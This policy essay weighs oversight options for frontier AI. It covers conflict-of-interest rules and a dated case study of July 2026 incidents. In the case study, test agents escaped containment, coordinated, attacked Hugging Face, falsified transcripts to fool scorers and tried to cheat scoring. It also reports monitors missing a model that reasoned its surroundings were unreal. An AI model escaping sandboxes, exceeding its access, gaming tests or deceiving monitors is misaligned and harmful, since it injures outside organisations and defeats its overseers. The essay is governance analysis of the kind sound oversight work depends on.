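There is, however, evidence of selective reporting in AI. Chatbot Arena, which began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks AI models by asking people to compare answers from two anonymous ones. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score makes its models look better than they are. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis, and several of the researchers behind it worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta.

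### What the Royal Society letter's rule cost

The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* barred people with significant ties to AI companies from signing, which is why Terence Tao did not sign it. The rule might also have excluded Aaronson, who spent two years working on safety at OpenAI.

The rule was still a good choice for that letter. Its signatories were giving evidence about mathematics, which didn't require having worked at a company, and enough eminent mathematicians were left to make the point. A team checking OpenAI's sandboxes would lose much more from the same rule, because few people outside the companies have the relevant experience.

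Social media research suggests that barring researchers with company ties would exclude a minority of the field but most of its leading researchers. Only 21% of the researchers in Bak-Coleman and West's sample had ties to the four companies, but almost everyone who had published six or more of the papers did.

### Rules for conflicts of interest

Less drastic rules deal with particular conflicts, and each has its own cost in experts.

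| Rule | What it guards against | What it costs in experts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden ties | Almost nobody |
| Pooled or public funding | A company rewarding friendly scientists | Nobody, if someone else supplies enough money |
| Fixed terms | Members trying to please whoever could dismiss them | People who can't leave their research for long |
| Waiting periods | Loyalty to a recent employer, or hope of a job | Recent company staff, whose knowledge is freshest |
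| Bar on shareholdings | Personal profit from a favourable finding | Former staff who can't or won't sell their shares |

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest place to begin. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the main association for language-processing research did not require a conflict-of-interest statement at its conferences, and suggested adding a simple statement or checkbox to the paper submission process. The need for disclosure was evident in 2024, when many mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath, a test of AI's mathematical ability, without knowing that OpenAI was paying for it and would see most of the questions and answers. Epoch AI, which ran the project, later said it should have been more open.

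Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove the bias, however, and may increase it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers earned more if the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

Pooled funding addresses the incentive directly. The Health Effects Institute, an American body that studies air pollution, has taken money from both the government and carmakers since 1980. When industry challenged an influential Harvard study linking pollution to early deaths, the institute had independent scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the main findings. A similar fund for AI could pay for university research without letting any one company choose the scientists. It would be expensive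 because it would have to pay for computing power as well as salaries.

Fixed terms work best when they are non-renewable and long enough for members to learn the job. Members who can be reappointed may start trying to please whoever appoints them. Long terms have a drawback in AI, because someone who left a frontier laboratory three years ago has never worked with anything like its current models. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods before company staff become auditors and before auditors join a company. A one-year wait would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest while the person's knowledge was still useful.

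Most professors could easily comply with a ban on shareholdings, as long as it exempts the broad funds that hold their pensions. Former employees of private companies would find it harder, because they often can't sell their shares until the company allows it. Companies can also use shares to keep people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. An overseer that wanted to recruit former employees would have to let them sell their shares over time or keep them off cases involving their old employer.

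Strict conflict-of-interest rules can make it hard to fill advisory committees. In 2007 Congress made the FDA reduce the number of exemptions it gave to advisers with financial conflicts. Congress removed the limit five years later, after complaints that the agency could not find enough qualified people. Officials can also use independence as a pretext for excluding academic scientists. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees. That excluded many university researchers but not people paid by the industries the agency regulates. Federal courts ruled against the policy in 2020.

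The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, has a better compromise. When it assesses whether a substance causes cancer, it can invite specialists who have essential knowledge and a conflict of interest to attend the meeting and answer questions, but they do not write the conclusions or vote on them. An AI committee could treat former company staff and scientists like Tao the same way. Its voting members would still need to know enough to notice when a specialist left something out.

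## Which powers would have mattered in the July 2026 breaches

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic then found similar cases of its own. Both companies published dated accounts, so we can ask who could have stepped in at each point and what they would have needed to know.

### What happened, and who noticed

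OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. For these tests, it had reduced the safeguards its products use to block such attacks, so safety depended mainly on the closed test environment. AI agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate and reached the internet. From 11 to 13 July, without any human telling them to, they attacked Hugging Face and obtained passwords and some private data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents in contact with each other, of which roughly 700 joined the attack.

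Signs of trouble preceded the breaches. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff fixed the faults they found and testing resumed, but the people leading that response did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

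Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents, and it admitted responsibility two days later.

Anthropic began checking its old cybersecurity tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

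| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's part in it on 21 July |
| Three Anthropic incidents | The earliest in April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July |
| A fourth Anthropic incident | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |
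| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | May | Outside researchers | September |

### The letter to Congress and the official response

On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency (UVA Darden, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, 2026).

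About 40 organisations and ten individuals, most of them academics, wrote to Congress on 31 July. Their letter, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), asks Congress to investigate immediately and to consider stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight. The signatories argue that OpenAI chose the models' abilities and goals, and the test environment, so the public and other companies should not bear the risk. They point out that a voluntary industry alliance cannot compel anyone to join. They want states to keep the right to pass stricter laws, but do not name an overseer.

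California's legislature held a hearing on 10 August, and the state's attorney general announced an investigation. In Washington, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation on 10 September, nearly six weeks after the letter, and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). The same day, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

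### Reporting and access

A duty to report could have helped before the attack, but only if it defined incidents more broadly than American state laws do. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They found it unclear whether the Hugging Face breach qualified. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that a California emergency official told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably fell outside Europe's reporting duty too, because of the exemption for testing.

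Suppose the law had covered every containment failure and the deadlines had run from 5 July, when OpenAI's security staff began investigating the outage. New York's 72-hour deadline, which takes effect in January, would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have required one by 20 July, a week after the attack. Even the earlier report might have achieved little, because staff who did not know about the signs in May would probably have described a broken server and some exposed passwords. An official would have had to ask what the agents were doing there.

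The benefit of sharing reports between companies is easier to show. Anthropic searched for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and took one day to find some going back three months. One happened in June. If OpenAI had understood and shared what its staff saw in late May, Anthropic might have found the open connection in time to prevent that incident.

An inspector with access to OpenAI's records could have connected the signs in May with the outage in July, but would have had a great deal to read. When Anthropic later widened its own search to about 481 million transcripts, an automated scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. That review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. Records can also be false. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, because they thought the test's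 scorer would read them.

Outside access was useful after the attack. OpenAI (2026) first said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR found that the agents could already produce the required answers, and that most were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack. At Anthropic, even preparing for an outside review helped, since staff discovered the fourth incident after noticing overlooked transcripts while assembling files for METR.

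No American regulator had a right to those records in July, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August. Congress could have issued subpoenas, but members wrote letters first. Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that Anthropic had withheld its logs and had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year.

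### Standards and approval

A binding containment standard would have had the best chance of preventing the incidents. At Anthropic, someone needed to check that the test machines were offline, and the company accepts that careful checks and live monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner. OpenAI's case was harder because its models exploited a flaw nobody knew about. A standard would have had to require either monitoring good enough to catch an escape quickly or full disconnection, which the 420 scientists recommend as the starting point in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*.

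The standard would also have to cover testers outside the frontier companies, since the same contractor had built the environments for all four Anthropic incidents. Public testers can fail too. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a rule about checking connections would not have been enough. The standard would also have had to limit what the model could do online.

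In July, no authority could impose such a standard on a company's internal tests, and companies needed no approval to run them. Requiring permission before release would have made no difference at OpenAI, because the model that led the attack was a research prototype the company never planned to release.

Approval before internal use would have come early enough, but a regulator would normally want to see test results first, and the breaches happened during testing. An official who relied on Anthropic's assessments of its models would also have had little reason to refuse permission, since the company admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Approving the place where the tests are run would make more sense. American regulators do this with dangerous pathogens, which a laboratory may not hold until it has registered and shown that it can contain them.

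### Stopping and punishing

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day it recognised the problem. Anthropic also halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts. Both companies were able to stop their tests, but from 8 to 19 July OpenAI didn't know that it needed to. The AI Kill Switch Act would therefore have done little during the attack unless someone had also been watching the agents.

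A stop order could have mattered earlier, when OpenAI resumed testing after the outage. An official who knew about the signs in May could have kept testing paused until the company understood those signs. That official would have needed clear legal authority, which no American agency had. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the prototype and delayed its largest training runs on its own initiative. A regulator with the power to order a stop could have decided when it was safe to resume.

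Punishment comes too late to stop an attack, but the threat of it might have made OpenAI's executives take their employees' warnings about poor monitoring more seriously. It is unclear what the company could be punished for. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co considers it too early to say whether anyone broke American computer-crime law. Another firm, HSF Kramer (2026), finds that victims have the same duties to notify people as before, but that it is much less clear who is responsible for an agent's acts. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The attorney general would have no case over the missing report if the breach fell below the law's threshold.

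Large fines for the incident itself could also encourage companies to stay silent. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If the company had expected a ruinous penalty, it could have said nothing and probably avoided detection. It would be better to reserve the heaviest fines for companies that hide an incident or ignore a known fault.

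### Which overseer could have acted

An embedded evaluator had the best chance of seeing the danger in time. METR's first assessment inside the companies ended in March. In May, METR reported 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping their test environments (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Governments and companies had this public warning two months before the attack, but nobody was required to act on it. An evaluator still at OpenAI in early July could have urged the company to keep the tests off, but only a regulator could have ordered it to.

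A regulator would have needed staff who could tell an ordinary outage from a containment failure. California nearly had stronger rules, but in 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the breach. An annual audit might have exposed the weak monitoring, but only if the auditors had examined internal tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack.

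The case for having no new body is stronger here than critics of the companies might expect. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself, OpenAI admitted its part a day after making the connection, and Anthropic searched its files without being ordered to. However, Hugging Face had already gone public when OpenAI did so, so the episode does not show what OpenAI would have done about a breach that no victim had noticed. Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office found the breakout in the German case, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

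In the table, the middle column gives documented facts. The last column is a judgement about what might have happened.

| Power or overseer | Documented | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | California found no duty to report; Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's disclosure | An earlier shared report might have prevented Anthropic's June incident |
| Access | METR corrected the account of the agents' motive | An inspector might have linked the signs in May and July |
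| Standard-setting | No binding standard covered internal tests | Best chance of prevention |
| Approval | OpenAI never planned to release the main model | Useful only if it covered the test environment |
| Stop | OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day it recognised the problem | Could have kept the tests off after 5 July; little use during the attack |
| Sanction | Legal responsibility remained unclear | Might have encouraged better monitoring, or more secrecy |
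| International body | No incident register existed | Could have warned other companies, but not within three days |
| Government regulator | No American agency had clear authority to stop the tests | Could have acted in early July if it had known about May |
| Embedded evaluator | METR published 44 earlier incidents in May | Most likely to recognise the danger, but unable to stop the tests |
| Scientific panel | The UN panel published its brief in September | Could have drawn governments' attention to METR's May findings |
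| Citizens' assembly | None had set a rule for such tests | Could have decided in advance how much risk companies may impose on outsiders |
| No new body | The victim contained the attack; both companies disclosed voluntarily | Works less well when no victim notices |

### How air accident investigators work

Aviation has long experience of learning from failures like these. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends a team to the wreckage, secures the flight recorders and can subpoena records and witnesses. The airline and the manufacturer supply engineers who know the aircraft, but the board runs the investigation and excludes the companies' lawyers and insurers.

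The board usually publishes the basic facts within about a month and its conclusions a year or two later. It names a probable cause, which can include a pilot's error or a company's poor management, but people suing for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence. This gives witnesses less reason to hold back. The board sends recommendations to the Department of Transportation, which must reply in writing within 90 days. Regulators and the courts make their own inquiries and handle any punishment.

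Aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lesson.

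The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a far weaker basis. METR's team, which included a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose which dates and questions the team could examine, and could redact non-public information. The team did not investigate OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned remedies. METR's only payment was computing credits, of which it used about $400,000 worth. Unlike the NTSB, METR needed an invitation, and it admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this worry had affected some of its decisions about the text.

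Anthropic has since offered METR better terms for an investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and search their training data for the origins of the misbehaviour. An AI accident board would need those rights in law, along with a rule that companies preserve their logs. It would also need to examine managers' decisions. Anthropic calls its own review a "blameless postmortem". This approach can encourage staff to be frank, but a company investigating itself can also use it to spare its executives.

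### What a visible breach leaves out

Unlike the Hugging Face attack, a slow loss of control might have no victim, date or trail of records. A company could give its agents a little more authority each month until its staff could no longer check the agents' work or manage without them. No single day would call for an incident report, so a body that investigates incidents, as an air accident board does, would have nothing to examine.

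The attack also makes containment look like a more complete solution than it is. A standard for sealed test environments offers little protection once a company lets a model write the company's code or train its own successor, because a flaw in such a model could do harm without the model leaving the place where it was meant to work.

Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In May, OpenAI's staff could not know which odd behaviour would matter in July, and an overseer would have had to pick that behaviour out from many harmless faults.

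Serious flaws can be hard to recognise even with the full record. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were mainly operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way that let them carry on with the task. It could not find a single root cause. It also tried out new monitors designed to read a model's reasoning and detect sabotage or recklessness, but they missed the most worrying incident because the model had argued so persuasively that nothing around it was real. An overseer looking for that kind of flaw would need regular access to models and their training, even when no one had reported an incident.
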